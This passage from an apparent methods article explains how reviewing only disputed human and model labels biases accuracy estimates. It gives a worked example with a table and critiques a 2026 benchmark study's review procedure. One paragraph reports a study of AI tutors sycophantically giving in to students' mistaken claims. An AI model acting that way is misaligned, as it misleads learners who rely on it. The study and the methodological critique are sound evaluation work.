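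Reviewing only the disputed items also misses errors that the human and model labels share. Medical researchers have long known of this flaw in discrepant analysis, which compares a new test with an imperfect established one and uses a third test only on the patients whose results differ. The review article *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* advises against the procedure because it gives biased estimates of accuracy.

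Suppose a human and a model label 1,000 pairs that have correct answers. They agree on 800 and disagree on 200. An expert reviews the 200 and sides with the model on 120 and the human on 80. If the developer assumes that the 800 agreed labels are correct, the model's accuracy is 92% and the human's is 88%. Now suppose the expert also reviews a random 100 of the agreed pairs and finds that both annotators were wrong on 15. This implies about 120 errors among the 800:

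| | Model's accuracy | Human's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reviews only the disputed pairs | 92% | 88% |
| Expert also reviews a sample of agreed pairs | 80% | 76% |

The model's lead is four points either way, because a shared error lowers both scores equally. Reviewing disputed pairs therefore shows which annotator is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is. Even a small sample of agreed pairs can reveal a serious problem. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy is roughly 73% to 85%, well below 92%.

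If a developer scores one model against human labels and then reviews only the disagreements, the model's score can't fall, because every reviewed item was already counted as a model error. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used a version of this procedure in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, with two models that checked 235 summaries for unsupported claims. Two of the researchers reviewed the 41 summaries on which the models and the original label didn't all agree. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

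Some of the original labels probably were wrong, but the new scores are likely too high. The researchers treated the other 194 labels as correct without checking them. If 5% of those were wrong, Gemini's accuracy would be 92%. The review also wasn't blind, since the reviewers saw the original label and both models' explanations. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote decided the label, and two of the five votes came from the models being tested.

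*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) shows the value of checking agreed labels too. Two model judges assessed whether AI tutors gave in to students' mistaken claims. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases where the judges disagreed and a random 100 where they agreed. In 10 of those 100, both judges had passed a response that the researchers considered sycophantic.

For preference pairs, the reviewer should see agreed and disputed pairs mixed together, without either annotator's label. A reviewer who knows that every pair is disputed may look for reasons to overturn the human label. The reviewer also needs the option to answer that either choice is reasonable. Suppose the expert in the example would have given this answer on 90 of the 200 disputed pairs, and sided with the model on 70 and the human on 40. The forced verdicts, 120 for the model and 80 for the human, would then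 have counted 90 differences of taste as 50 human errors and 40 model errors.
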